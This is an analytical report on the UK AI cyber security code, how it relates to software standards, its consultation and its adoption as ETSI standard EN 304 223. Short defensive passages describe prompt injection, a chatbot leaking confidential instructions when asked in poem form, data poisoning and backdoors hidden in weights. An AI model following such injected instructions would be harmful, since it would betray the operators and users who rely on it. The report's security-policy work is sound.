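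These measures are harder for a small firm. If only one of eight employees understands the training process, a colleague's approval may be a formality. The firm could focus on the few moments when a change matters most, for example by paying an outside specialist to review the fine-tuning data before each major release and giving a director control of the signing key.

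## How do the AI requirements relate to software-security standards?

Programmers were using many of the measures in the UK AI code, such as restricting access, logging changes and checking downloads, long before large language models existed, and several standards describe how to do it. The UK government treats AI security as a subset of cyber security and presents the UK AI code as an addendum to its code for software in general.

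### One company, several codes

DSIT has published five codes on cyber security. In DSIT's *Cyber security codes of practice*, officials explain which organisations should follow which. They call the scheme modular, because a company starts with the code for everyone and adds others according to what it makes:

- Every organisation that relies on digital services should follow the Cyber Governance Code and get a Cyber Essentials certificate.
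- Companies that supply software, or products containing software, should also follow the Software code.
- If their technology includes AI, they should add the UK AI code. Internet-connected consumer devices and apps have codes of their own.

The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) gives boards and directors 22 actions under five headings: risk management, strategy, people, incident planning, and assurance and oversight. Under the code, directors agree who owns the organisation's cyber risks, decide how much risk to accept, require formal reports at least every quarter, and make sure staff rehearse the incident plan at least once a year. These duties matter at an AI company because an engineer usually can't delay a release until the model weights are better protected. The UK AI code leaves directors' responsibilities to the governance code.

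The government designed the governance code for medium and large organisations but wants small ones to apply its principles too. In the eight-person firm with the contract model, the directors and the engineers are the same people, so the firm would have to work out how quarterly reporting applies to it.

Cyber Essentials is a certification scheme based on five technical controls against common attacks. According to DSIT, organisations with a certificate are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference may exist because organisations that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with.

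The government published the AI addendum more than three months before the final version of the code it supplements.

### The Software code

Pat McFadden, then a Cabinet minister, launched DSIT's *Software Security Code of Practice* (2025) at the CyberUK conference on 7 May 2025, with the endorsement of Canada's national cyber security centre. The draft had 21 provisions, according to Deloitte, and the final version has 14 principles. The text of DSIT's *Software Security Code of Practice*, last updated in January 2026, groups them into four themes:

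- **Secure design and development.** Vendors follow an established development framework, assess the risks of third-party components, test software and updates before distribution, and make the safest settings the default.
- **Build environment security.** They protect the systems that turn source code into a finished product.
- **Secure deployment and maintenance.** They distribute software securely, run a process for reporting vulnerabilities, and provide timely updates.
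- **Communication with customers.** They state what support they provide, give at least a year's notice before it ends, and share information about notable incidents.

All 14 principles are requirements, and each vendor should appoint a senior leader to make sure the organisation meets them. The principles are short because their readers are executives. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that much of the detail is in separate technical guidance.

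The build environment deserves its own theme because an attack there can bypass code review. Programmers can review each other's source code before the build environment compiles it into the program that customers install. An intruder who controls this step can add malicious code after the review, and the vendor will sign and distribute it. In 2020 attackers did this to SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers received the altered updates. Under the Software code, vendors must protect the build environment against unauthorised access (principle 2.1) and control and log changes to it (2.2). It should be separate from the places where people write and test code.

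DSIT defines a build environment as the place where software is "compiled, built and packaged". For a trained model, the closest equivalent is the training pipeline, which turns data and code into weights, but it isn't clear whether a training cluster meets the definition. It would help if it did, because the UK AI code requires dedicated environments for development and model tuning but has no explicit requirement to log changes to them.

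### What MOVEit shows about software and AI

The UK government gave the 2023 attack on MOVEit, which compromised sensitive data in thousands of organisations, as one example of the attacks it hoped the two codes would prevent. MOVEit is a file-transfer program made by the US company Progress Software. In May 2023 a criminal group known as Clop began using a flaw that the company didn't know about to steal files from customers' servers, and then demanded money for not publishing them. Some victims had never bought MOVEit, but the criminals stole their employees' records from a payroll provider that used it.

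The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an outsider sends a program some text and the program's database runs part of it as a command. Programmers had known for about two decades how to prevent this, so the MOVEit attack is a good argument for the Software code's principles on secure development, testing and updates. The build environment rules would not have helped, because the criminals exploited a mistake in the genuine product.

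The attack did not involve AI, so it is a weaker argument for the UK AI code, but it helps explain why AI might need extra rules. A software standard can require vendors to use the known remedy for SQL injection. Prompt injection has no equally reliable remedy, so an AI standard has to rely on measures that limit the damage.

### The established standards

**ISO/IEC 27001** is an international standard for managing information security. To get a certificate, an organisation assesses its risks, chooses measures to address them, and checks those measures against a list of 93 controls, explaining any it leaves out. An outside auditor checks the management system and returns for regular reviews. The certificate covers how the organisation manages security and is not a test of any product. The organisation decides which parts of the business to include. An AI company could have a valid certificate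 that covers its offices and customer database but not its training cluster, so a buyer should ask about the scope.

Sotiropoulos lists the documents his implementation guide aligns with. They include ISO/IEC 42001, a similar management standard for AI, and ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI that was still a draft when he wrote.

**NIST's Secure Software Development Framework** (SP 800-218), published in 2022, describes what a software producer should do but does not prescribe tools. Its practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. NIST does not certify companies against it. DSIT lists it among the international practices that the Software code reflects, so a vendor that already uses it has done some of the work of meeting the code. NIST published a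 draft revision in December 2025.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI and powerful general-purpose models (SP 800-218A). A profile adapts an existing framework to a particular field. This one keeps the framework's practices, notes where AI needs different treatment, and adds tasks such as protecting training data and weights from unauthorised change. It also adds a practice of checking data for signs of poisoning or tampering before use. The profile covers developing models but not operating them, so a company that runs someone else's model needs other guidance.

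A **software bill of materials** (SBOM) lists a program's components, with their versions and licences. It is mainly useful when somebody discovers a flaw in a widely used library. A company with up-to-date SBOMs can search them and find the affected products in minutes, instead of having engineers inspect each product.

The equivalent for AI is a machine learning bill of materials, which Sotiropoulos describes as a catalogue of models, datasets, parameters and training configurations. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to require both this and an SBOM from their suppliers. For the fraud-detection company, an SBOM would show whether its software included the malicious PyTorch component of December 2022, while the machine learning bill of materials would show which base model and payment records were used for each release. Neither list can show that a component is safe.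 The UK government cites SBOMs as a reference for its supply-chain principle, but no provision in the UK AI code requires one by name.

**SLSA** (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") deals with the build step. It began at Google, and an industry foundation now maintains it. Its build levels work as follows:

| Level | What the producer does | What this makes harder |
|---|---|---|
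| 0 | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| 1 | Provides a record of how it built the software | Releasing the wrong version by mistake |
| 2 | Builds on a hosted service that signs the record | Changing the software or the record after the build |
| 3 | Uses a hardened service that isolates each build and protects the signing keys | Tampering during the build |

A developer could apply the same idea to a model by treating the training run as the build. The signed record would identify the code, dataset and machines used. It would show whether somebody replaced the weights afterwards but, like a hash, would not reveal poisoned data that was already in the dataset.

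### Guidance written for AI

The UK AI code is based on guidelines that the NCSC and CISA published in November 2023. The guidelines cover secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance, and closely follow NIST's software framework. The final UK AI code keeps these stages in the same order and adds the end of a system's life. Some of its principles reuse the guidelines' headings, such as "Secure your supply chain". The main change is that the UK government turned much of the advice into requirements.

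DSIT copied or adapted several passages of the guidelines into the draft code as suggestions below the provisions. One was to consider what would happen to users and wider society if an attacker compromised part of the system. The final version leaves most such suggestions to the implementation guide.

NIST is developing more detailed controls for AI. In August 2025 it proposed a series of overlays that would adapt its catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53) to particular uses of AI. The five proposed overlays include ones for generative AI assistants, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Both projects were still at the draft stage in early 2026, so companies can use them for planning, but the wording may change.

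### Eight requirements compared

The table compares eight requirements in the UK AI code with the closest principles in the Software code. Classifying the rows required judgement, and some could reasonably go in a neighbouring category.

| UK AI code requirement | Closest Software code principle | Type | What is different for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities (6.4) | 3.2 | Ordinary | Little, though reports may concern a model's answers |
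| Follow secure software supply chain processes (7.1) | 1.2 | Ordinary | The components include models and datasets |
| Release hashes for model components (8.1.2) | 3.1 | Ordinary | Very little, because a weight file is still a file |
| Track assets and control versions (5.2) | 1.2 and 2.2 | Adapted | Versions must cover data, weights and prompts as well as code |
| Test security before release (9.1) | 1.3 | Adapted | Passing a test once doesn't guarantee the same result next time |
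| Provide security updates where possible (11.1) | 3.5 | Adapted | A fix may require more training |
| Check and clean data when designing the model (5.4.1) | None | New | Data determines how the system behaves |
| Record the sources of public training data (8.2) | None | New | Developers may discover poisoning long after training |

Both new requirements concern training data. This fits with the DSIT risk assessment, which tagged only about a third of the weaknesses it found as specific to AI.

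The Software code requires vendors to give a year's notice before they stop supporting a product, but the UK AI code has no equivalent rule. A company that builds its service on somebody else's model could face serious disruption if the provider withdrew the model at short notice. The UK AI code is therefore not a complete security standard on its own.

### Patching a model

A programmer can usually trace a flaw in ordinary software to particular lines of code, correct them and send customers the new version. The correction may cause other problems, but the programmer can see what changed and reason about which functions it affects.

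A model has no line of code that makes it obey a malicious instruction. The behaviour comes from the combined effect of millions or billions of weights. Suppose a customer-service chatbot reveals confidential instructions when a user asks for them in the form of a poem. The developer could:

1. Add a filter that blocks such requests or answers. This is quick, but users may find wording that gets past it.
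2. Change the system prompt. This is also quick, but the model may not always follow the new instruction.
3. Fine-tune the model on examples of refusals. This changes the weights, and the model may start refusing harmless requests for poems.
4. Retrain the model without the data that caused the problem, if anyone can identify it. This may be slow and expensive, and could produce new weaknesses.

This explains the words "where possible" in the requirement to provide security updates.

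An AI provider that offers its model through an API can fix it for every customer at once, whereas customers who ran MOVEit on their own servers had to install Progress Software's patch themselves. But a customer's application may depend on the model's old behaviour, so the code recommends previews and versioned APIs. A developer that has released its weights for download can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone stop using the old one.

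### Comparing versions of a model

Version control for code is useful largely because people can read what changed. If a programmer changes ten lines, a reviewer sees those ten lines and can ask about them.

Comparing weights is much less informative. After more training, comparing a 7-billion-parameter model with its previous version could show billions of tiny changes, and nobody could tell by reading them whether the model had become safer or acquired a backdoor. The reviewer has to look at the training data and test the model's behaviour instead.

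Recreating a version of a model also takes more information than recreating a version of a typical program. For the program, the source code, its components and the build settings may be enough. For a model, the developer needs the training code, the exact dataset, the base model, the training settings and the random starting values. Even then, differences between machines can lead to slightly different weights. In some software projects, an outsider can check for tampering by rebuilding a program from its source code and confirming that the result is identical to the published file. This check doesn't work for a large language model, because few outsiders could afford to repeat the training and a small difference in the result wouldn't prove tampering.

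### Testing a model

A conventional software test checks that a particular input produces a particular output, and repeating it usually gives the same result if the code and its environment haven't changed. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, and users can phrase a request in countless ways. Testers of these models therefore measure how often an attack succeeds.

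Suppose a team tries 300 attack prompts and none of them works. The true success rate could still be about 1%. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A model with a 1% failure rate would pass this test about 5% of the time. An attacker who sent it 1,000 similar prompts would succeed about ten times on average. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the team would need about three million attempts without a success.

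The calculation also assumes that the attacker's prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers have good reason to look for kinds of prompts the testers didn't think of. Passing many tests is good evidence that known attacks rarely work, but weaker evidence about new ones.

### The review of 67 sources

DSIT commissioned a review of existing advice before it drafted the UK AI code. *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024) identified 45 separate recommendations in 67 publications. The publications dated from 2020 to January 2024, except for a few older research papers. Thirty were academic, 18 came from government bodies, 14 from technology companies, four from cross-sector initiatives and one from a news outlet or blog.

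Garraghan classified 27 of the recommendations as technical, such as limiting the number of queries or removing poisoned data. The other 18 were general, such as training staff and securing the supply chain. Garraghan is a professor at Lancaster University and heads the AI security company Mindgard, which stands to gain if organisations decide that AI needs special protection. However, not all of his conclusions support the case for special protection.

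He found that the new kinds of attack justified new recommendations, but that much of the existing advice, especially for organisations, was conventional cyber security. In his view, many publications treated AI security as separate from software security, even though AI is still software and data running on computer hardware. He suggested that this might be a way to introduce security specialists to AI and data scientists to security.

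There was little evidence that the recommendations work. Garraghan found 23 reported incidents or demonstrations against AI in real use, fewer than 30% of which were actual incidents. Researchers had examined how well the remedies worked on a live system in only two cases, and had tested most of the other technical measures only in laboratories.

Agreement between sources also meant less than it seemed to, because the major frameworks, including those of NIST, the NCSC, Google, MITRE and the security community OWASP, overlapped considerably and sometimes cited one another. Ten documents that repeat a recommendation may all rely on the same small body of research. For some attacks, the advice did not clearly fit the threat. Two frameworks listed at least 16 general controls against copying a model through its answers, but Garraghan could not always see how they would help. Encryption, for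 example, can't stop this attack, because the customer has to receive a usable answer.

DSIT quoted his support for new recommendations when it made the case for the code. Its summary of the review did not mention his finding that many recommendations were conventional or his doubts about the evidence.

DSIT also used the review to match publications to each principle in the code. Most principles have several, but the one on security updates has only a 2020 guide to auditing AI from the UK's data protection regulator. More research on updates would be useful, because they are one of the areas where a model differs most from ordinary software.

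Garraghan's review left out documents from standards bodies because many were unfinished or behind paywalls. It could show that AI advice resembled ordinary security practice, but without those documents it could not show how much of the advice was already in standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. The Belfast team included standards documents in its mapping but did not set out to compare requirements line by line.

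### Does AI need a separate standard?

The case against a separate AI standard is that companies would have more documents to read and more evidence to collect, often for the same measure. AI systems are software, and the Software code already applies to any software that vendors supply to businesses. Many companies also follow ISO/IEC 27001 or NIST's framework already.

For the small firm with the contract model, the governance code's 22 actions, the Software code's 14 principles and the UK AI code's 72 provisions add up to 108 items, before counting Cyber Essentials. Many of them overlap. For example, one policy for reporting vulnerabilities would cover that item in both the Software code and the UK AI code. The work is less than the total suggests, but someone still has to find the overlaps, and a firm of eight is unlikely to have a compliance specialist.

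The UK government replies that AI carries different risks from other software, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, and that its developers manage data differently. It also argues that companies in the AI supply chain need the basic requirements stated clearly. In 2024 DSIT added that standards bodies were paying only limited attention to baseline security for AI. The modular scheme is meant to reduce duplication by building each specialised code on a general one.

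The government is right that AI needs some requirements of its own. A company could follow all 14 principles of the Software code and still keep no record of which web pages it trained on. ISO/IEC 27001 would let the company add such a record as a control, but it would do so only if somebody there had recognised the risk.

This doesn't settle whether those requirements need a separate document that also restates ordinary practice. NIST's profile instead adds AI tasks to a framework that developers already use, which makes it easy to see what is new. Restating a rule can create small differences in wording. For instance, the UK AI code requires developers to publish a vulnerability disclosure "policy", while the Software code requires vendors to publish a "process".

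Some of the repetition is justified, however, because the two UK codes have different audiences. DSIT wrote the Software code mainly for companies that sell proprietary software to other businesses, rather than for open-source developers. The UK AI code also covers developers of open models. If it contained only the additions for AI, a group that releases its model for free would have no clear baseline to add them to.

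An organisation that creates AI for its own use could miss relevant parts of the Software code if it reads only the UK AI code. In the UK AI code's table of examples, such an organisation falls within the scope of "this Code", with no mention of the Software code. Under the Software code, however, in-house developers should follow the themes on secure development and the build environment.

Publishing a mapping between the two codes would solve much of this problem with little work. DSIT already provides a mapping between the governance code and existing standards, and a self-assessment form that software vendors can share with customers. In 2024 it considered a similar document for AI developers, but dropped the idea because of the burden on organisations and possible legal liability. Adding an AI section to the software form would take less work than a new document, and vendors would describe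 their ordinary security measures only once.

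## How are such rules consulted on?

DSIT received 123 responses to its call for views on the draft UK AI code. It changed many provisions as a result, but kept its plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard. The European Commission instead had independent experts write the EU general-purpose AI code over several rounds.

### Why DSIT chose a voluntary code

Besides commissioning research, officials spoke to other governments and to experts in standards bodies before drafting the code. DSIT then judged the possible policies by seven criteria: costs and benefits, likely effectiveness, barriers to implementation, unintended consequences, consistency with other countries, fairness to different groups, and effects on innovation.

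It set aside or postponed seven alternatives:

- **Regulation.** DSIT wanted a fuller understanding of the evidence and more international agreement first.
- **A certification scheme.** It thought industry should lead any scheme, and that countries should agree on the requirements before anyone certified companies against them.
- **Guidance for businesses.** The NCSC had already published a lot, so DSIT only asked whether anyone needed more.
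- **Guidance for AI developers.** The NCSC's 2023 guidelines existed, and DSIT saw a code with specific actions as the next step. It considered guidance on a single phase of development, but the risk assessment had found weaknesses in every phase.
- **Guidance for consumers.** DSIT did not want to make users responsible for the security of products they had not built.
- **An awareness campaign.** It expected a code to do more, because users would have less to worry about if suppliers met the requirements.
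- **A form for developers to complete for their customers.** Besides the burden and the legal risk, DSIT doubted that the form would improve security as much as a code.

DSIT published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much weight each criterion had. It rejected regulation and certification as premature, so either could return once there is more evidence and agreement. The case against an awareness campaign is weaker, because a voluntary code depends on developers having heard of it. techUK argued in its response that the government needed an education effort whatever it decided about the code.

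### Twelve weeks with an election in the middle

The UK government planned to take comments for eight weeks, until 10 July 2024. The day after the launch, it corrected the table that defined Developers, System Operators and the other groups. The prime minister called a general election the following week, and on 24 May the government extended the deadline to 9 August. On 2 August it posted a reminder that it was still taking comments.

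The extension gave respondents less extra time than it appeared to. Nearly six of the twelve weeks fell in the pre-election period, when officials could not discuss the draft with industry. According to techUK, companies then had to wait to find out whether the new minister would continue the project, and by then many people were on holiday. techUK found it harder than usual to involve its members.

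DSIT's questionnaire had 28 closed questions and 22 open ones. Six of the closed questions were about the respondent, 12 each asked whether a particular principle in the draft belonged in the code, and the other ten covered the overall approach, costs, alternatives and anything DSIT had missed. The open questions were optional comment boxes, one for each of the 22 closed questions about policy.

DSIT also held workshops. techUK hosted one for its members and used their comments in its written response. BCS, the UK's professional body for IT, took part in a round-table. *BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT's submission to the Department for Science* (Penketh, 2024) compiles the views of nine BCS specialists. The published percentages included workshop comments only if an organisation also submitted them in writing.

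Organisations sent 68% of the 123 responses. Of the 72 that gave the location of their headquarters, 54% were in the UK and 26% in North America. They included the accountancy body ACCA as well as technology companies. English councils responded through LGA's *AI*, a joint response with two public-sector technology groups. Two responses came from other parts of the UK government.

### The results

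Respondents could skip most questions, so each percentage has a different base.

| Question | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with a voluntary code followed by a global standard? | 116 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Do you agree with the four groups of stakeholders? | 109 | 62% | 29% | 8% |
| Does the code give enough detail? | 107 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Do you support including this principle? (asked 12 times) | 101 to 108 | 83% to 90% | 5% to 9% | 6% to 9% |
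| Is anything missing from the code? | 100 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Would it have financial or other effects on your organisation? | 65 | 62% | 15% | 23% |
| Do you agree with the analysis of alternatives? | 98 | 64% | 20% | 15% |

The 80% amounts to about 93 responses. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told Parliament that respondents were "overwhelmingly supportive" (UK Parliament, *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security*, 2025). He gave the number of responses but no percentages.

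DSIT wrote that "a majority" had found the draft detailed enough, but the figure was 45%, or about 48 of 107 answers. It becomes a majority (about 59%) only if the "don't know" answers are left out. Even among those who said yes, the most common comment was a request for more detail. DSIT gave the level of support as one reason for putting the extra detail in Sotiropoulos's implementation guide instead of the code. There were good arguments for a separate guide, but this result did not support having one.

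DSIT asked only organisations about costs. About 40 of the 65 that answered expected some effect, and 35 of them explained their answer, but very few provided data. DSIT replied that it believed a successful attack would cost more than good security.

That comparison leaves out how likely an attack is and how much the code would reduce the risk. Suppose following the code costs a company £20,000 a year and a successful attack would cost it £500,000. The code saves the company money only if it lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack by more than four percentage points (20,000 ÷ 500,000). These figures are invented, and the call for views did not produce real ones.

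Some respondents doubted that enough people understood AI security. DSIT commissioned a study of the market and found a significant number of firms selling services that matched the code. This is somewhat reassuring, though a small developer may not be able to afford these services.

### How much the percentages can show

The margin-of-error formula used for the breach survey doesn't apply here, because the respondents weren't a random sample. They chose to reply, and people usually reply to a consultation because they have a professional interest or a strong opinion. Cyber security or IT professionals made up 44% of the individual respondents, and they may be keener on security rules than most people. Trade bodies may be more wary of new obligations. There is no way to work out how far these tendencies cancel out.

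The number of responses is also a poor guide to how many people they represent. DSIT counted techUK's response once, the same as a private individual's, although techUK has more than 1,000 member companies. techUK also encouraged members to send their own responses, so DSIT may have counted some views twice.

The question about the overall approach covered the code, the global standard and the choice of ETSI to develop it, but allowed only one answer. This was awkward for techUK because its members strongly favoured international standards, but most of those who contributed saw no need for a new national code.

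Respondents could also give the same answer for opposite reasons. Among those who rejected the approach, some thought a new standard was unnecessary and others wanted compulsory requirements at once. BCS answered yes to the approach, but Penketh also recorded that it recommended mandatory breach reporting and quarterly risk reports instead of a voluntary code. BCS answered no to the principle on communicating with end-users because one of its specialists thought the principle should cover more people, but in DSIT's figures this answer looks like opposition.

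DSIT nevertheless cited the scale of support when it decided not to make the requirements compulsory. The 80% figure can't justify that decision, because the question did not offer a compulsory code as an alternative, and at least one organisation that said yes wanted the code to be compulsory.

The written comments also need to be read with care. DSIT called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of respondents to a question raised it. Only 32 people explained their answer on the overall approach, so if DSIT calculated the share from those comments, five people raising a theme would have been enough. DSIT also reported 28 comments from people who rejected its analysis of alternatives, but only about 20 people (20% of 98) had answered no, so some of the comments must have come from others.

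A call for views is much better at finding mistakes than at measuring opinion, because a valid criticism deserves an answer even if only one respondent makes it. The draft used the term "data controllers" for organisations that manage data for AI, but the term already has a meaning in data protection law. Many respondents objected, and DSIT changed it to "Data Custodians". In *Cybersecurity of AI* (2024), the IET, an engineering body, thought the code was a sensible mechanism but that DSIT had not fully considered AI that controls physical equipment.

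### What changed between the draft and the final code

The draft had 73 provisions and the final version has 72, but DSIT rewrote, moved or replaced many of them. The most significant changes for security were:

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final code, January 2025 | DSIT's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposal of data and models | Not covered | Required (13.1 and 13.2) | Respondents' requests and international definitions of the AI life cycle |
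| Cryptographic hashes | Recommended as part of the documentation (8.1.1) | Developers must release them for components they share (8.1.2) | Hashes should help others verify components |
| Logging by System Operators | All inputs and outputs, recommended (12.1) | System and user actions, required (12.1) | "Inputs and outputs" had caused confusion |
| Restoring a known good state | Required (5.3) | Recommended (5.3.1) | Feedback |
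| Safeguards on outputs that do not rely on AI | Required (4.1) | Replaced by a recommendation to enable human oversight (4.1) | Some respondents misunderstood the principle and others found it burdensome |
| Red teaming or other adversarial testing | Recommended (9.2.2) | Removed, though the code recommends independent testers (9.2.1) | Too prescriptive, with no agreed international framework |
| Review of staff training material | At least every six months (1.1.1) | Regularly (1.1) | Fixed periods were too prescriptive |
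| Public training data | Developers must check that it will not compromise security (7.3.1) | Developers must document its source and use (8.2) | No specific reason |

The final numbers in the table come from the published code. DSIT's response numbers some provisions differently. For example, it lists the duty to document public training data as 7.3.

DSIT did not always decide by how many respondents supported a suggestion. It added a new principle on disposal, although it had listed the end of a system's life among the less common suggestions, meaning that fewer than 15% of respondents raised it. If DSIT counted only the 48 people who commented on that question, no more than seven did. It also rejected calls for compulsory requirements, which were common enough to count as "frequently cited".

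Developers could hardly have met the draft requirement on public training data, because they have no reliable way to show that material from the public web is harmless. They can meet the final version, but it gives less protection, because a developer that trains on a poisoned page can still comply if it keeps the required record.

DSIT also dropped a recommendation to keep monitoring public data sources for changes. techUK had suggested limiting the monitoring to sources a developer was using, which would have been a reasonable compromise.

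One techUK member warned that an older version of a system might be vulnerable to newer attacks, and that an attacker might force a company to restore it. This is a good reason to check an old version before relying on it, but a weaker reason to make the ability to restore a clean version optional, because a company without a clean copy has nothing to check.

The lack of an agreed framework for red teaming would justify leaving the method open, which the draft already did by accepting other adversarial testing. The final code still requires security testing, but its testing principle no longer mentions testers who behave like attackers.

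Losing the requirement for safeguards on outputs may matter more than losing the one on red teaming. A simple program that blocks any payment above a fixed limit will work even if the model has followed a hidden instruction. A human reviewer can do the same job, but may be busy or too trusting.

The change from "should" to "shall" in the logging provision is easy to miss because DSIT described the provision only as "slightly amended". The change helps investigators, who need records after an attack. The new wording may also ease a techUK member's concern about models that run on people's phones, where recording every input and output would be intrusive.

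Some published responses closely match the final text. techUK asked DSIT to add risk management to the title of the principle on threats, and it did. The draft referred to data a system "was controlled on", and the final code uses techUK's correction, "trained on". The draft required developers to validate that certain security controls were in place. techUK proposed that they "should" verify this, and the final code says "should verify".

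DSIT promised to treat responses as confidential, so outsiders can compare the code only with responses that respondents published themselves. DSIT accepted several of techUK's wording changes, though other respondents may have asked for the same ones. It rejected techUK's broader objections and kept the national code and its "shall" requirements, although techUK's members had argued that a code of practice should contain only recommendations.

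### How the EU drafted its code

The European Commission's AI Office began work on the EU general-purpose AI code with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the process, including model providers, other businesses, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Thirteen independent experts chaired or co-chaired four working groups:

1. transparency and copyright
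2. identifying and assessing systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models)
3. technical measures to reduce those risks
4. governance measures to reduce them

The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. Participants sent written comments after each one and discussed the text in meetings. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the AI Act.

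Publishing several drafts let participants see what the chairs had done with their comments and object to changes before the text was final. In the UK, DSIT tested its revised code with "close stakeholders" in industry and government, but nobody outside that group could comment on the new logging requirement before DSIT published it. Others could still try to change it later, when ETSI turned the code into a standard.

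techUK wanted a process more like that of a standards body, with numbered lines, a named editor and a procedure for resolving each comment. This would have made it much easier to see why DSIT accepted or rejected a suggestion. DSIT instead grouped the comments into themes and replied to those.

Consulting in several rounds also makes more work for participants. They had two weeks to comment on the first EU draft, while respondents to the UK call had twelve weeks. A large AI company can assign lawyers and engineers to every draft, but a charity with one policy officer may have to choose which meetings to attend. According to techUK, even large companies with policy teams had struggled with the number of UK proposals.

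In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained mainly about unequal access. They said model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups had much less opportunity to influence the text. The Commission had announced the workshops openly and justified them by saying that the code was for providers. The AI Act lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up a code, and gives academics and civil society a supporting role.

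Consulting the providers is reasonable because they know how their models work and which measures are practical. But they also have a financial interest in weaker rules, and outsiders often can't check their claims about cost or feasibility. The providers did not get everything they wanted, despite their access. Meta refused to sign the final code, arguing that it went beyond the AI Act. Measuring the providers' influence would require comparing each draft with what they had asked for, including in the workshops.

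The same test would be harder to carry out in the UK, because DSIT did not name the "close stakeholders" who saw its revised text or publish what they asked it to change.

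## How did the UK code become a European standard, and how is compliance checked?

The UK government planned from the start to take its AI code to an international standards body, and chose ETSI. ETSI kept all 72 provisions when it turned the code into a technical specification and then a European Standard. Agreeing on a method for checking whether a company meets them has taken longer.

### Why ETSI?

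ETSI is one of three standards organisations that the EU officially recognises, alongside CEN and CENELEC, which work together on AI. ETSI (2026) reports more than 900 members from over 60 countries, including companies, universities and governments, so the UK could still play a leading part there after leaving the EU. ETSI already had a committee on AI security, and its standards are free to download, which helps a baseline reach small firms.

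The UK had already worked through ETSI on its 2018 code for internet-connected consumer devices, which ETSI turned into a technical specification in 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. That precedent probably made ETSI the obvious choice for the AI code.

### From specification to European Standard

An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification fairly quickly because it doesn't need a vote of national standards bodies. ETSI completed TS 104 223 on 15 April 2025, less than eleven weeks after the UK published its code. The committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, said in slides about its work that the specification was based on the UK's public consultation. ETSI (2025) announced the specification on 23 April, describing 13 principles that expand into 72 "trackable principles", its term for the provisions.

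A European Standard needs the approval of national standards bodies. On 8 September 2025, ETSI opened a procedure for comments and votes. It closed on 8 December, and ETSI adopted EN 304 223 the same day.

Adoption also gave the national bodies duties that a technical specification does not create. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 as a national standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. Estonia's edition, for example, has been valid since 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its edition on 6 January 2026.

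These deadlines apply to standards bodies, not to companies. The UK government wanted a "global standard", but national bodies outside ETSI's European system have no duty to adopt this one, so its influence elsewhere depends on whether governments and buyers choose to use it.

### What ETSI changed

No requirement in the UK AI code became a recommendation in EN 304 223, or the reverse. ETSI renumbered the provisions, so the one on hashes went from 8.1.2 to 5.2.4-1.2. The more important changes are in the text around the provisions:

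| Subject | UK AI code | EN 304 223 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to other codes | Addendum to the Software code | Separate document | Readers are not directed to the Software code |
| System Operators | Organisations that deploy AI in their infrastructure | Also covers organisations responsible for ongoing maintenance | A maintenance contractor may have duties |
| End-users | Employees and UK consumers | Employees and consumers | The definition is no longer limited to UK consumers |
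| Resellers that neither develop nor deploy AI | Probably outside the code | Not mentioned | Their position is less clear |
| EU AI Act | Roles not matched to the Act | Developers can be "providers"; System Operators can be "deployers" or providers | Companies can compare their roles under the two documents |
| Other standards and frameworks | Signposted as relevant reading | Listed as informative references | Companies do not need to follow them to conform |

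Because EN 304 223 drops the link to the Software code, a company that follows only the standard could miss the code's rules on protecting the build environment and giving customers a year's notice before support ends.

The change shown in the last row of the table resolved a problem that ETSI had created in the technical specification. TS 104 223 listed 21 documents as normative references, which it described as "necessary for the application of the present document", rather than as informative references, which are only helpful. They included a software toolkit from Nvidia, ISO/IEC 27001 and OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks from its own models. Taken literally, this would have required even a small charity to apply OpenAI's framework.

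EN 304 223 has no normative references. ETSI moved all 21 references to the informative list and explained that conformance does not require them. A company can therefore meet the standard without an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or any other certificate. If it already has one, its access records and risk assessments may still be useful evidence of conformance.

SecurityWorldMarket reported in *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) that the standard had been "extensively reviewed", but the reviewers appear to have left most of the wording alone. The definition of End-users still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects, although the document is no longer a code, and the awkward definition of Affected Entities is unchanged. ETSI also added two cross-references that appear to be the wrong way round. The one for securing data points to the clause on supply chains, and the one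 for open source points to the clause on infrastructure. Readers can work out what ETSI probably meant, but assessors need unambiguous wording.

The UK government had promised to update its code to match the ETSI standard. According to a January 2026 article on wired-gov, the update was coming soon. The differences are small, so a company following the UK text would have little to change.

### The guide and the assessment method

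ETSI planned two companion documents. One is TR 104 128, a guide published in May 2025 that gives examples of how to meet the provisions. It is a technical report, a type of ETSI document that explains and cannot add requirements. According to the law firm Hunton, in *UK publishes AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide*, the UK government was submitting Sotiropoulos's guide as the basis for TR 104 128.

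TS 104 216 is the companion document to EN 304 223 for assessors. Wired-gov described it as still in development in January 2026, a month after ETSI adopted the standard, although the standard already cites it as guidance on how to "evaluate and validate AI systems" against the provisions. Companies therefore still had no agreed way to test whether they met the agreed requirements.

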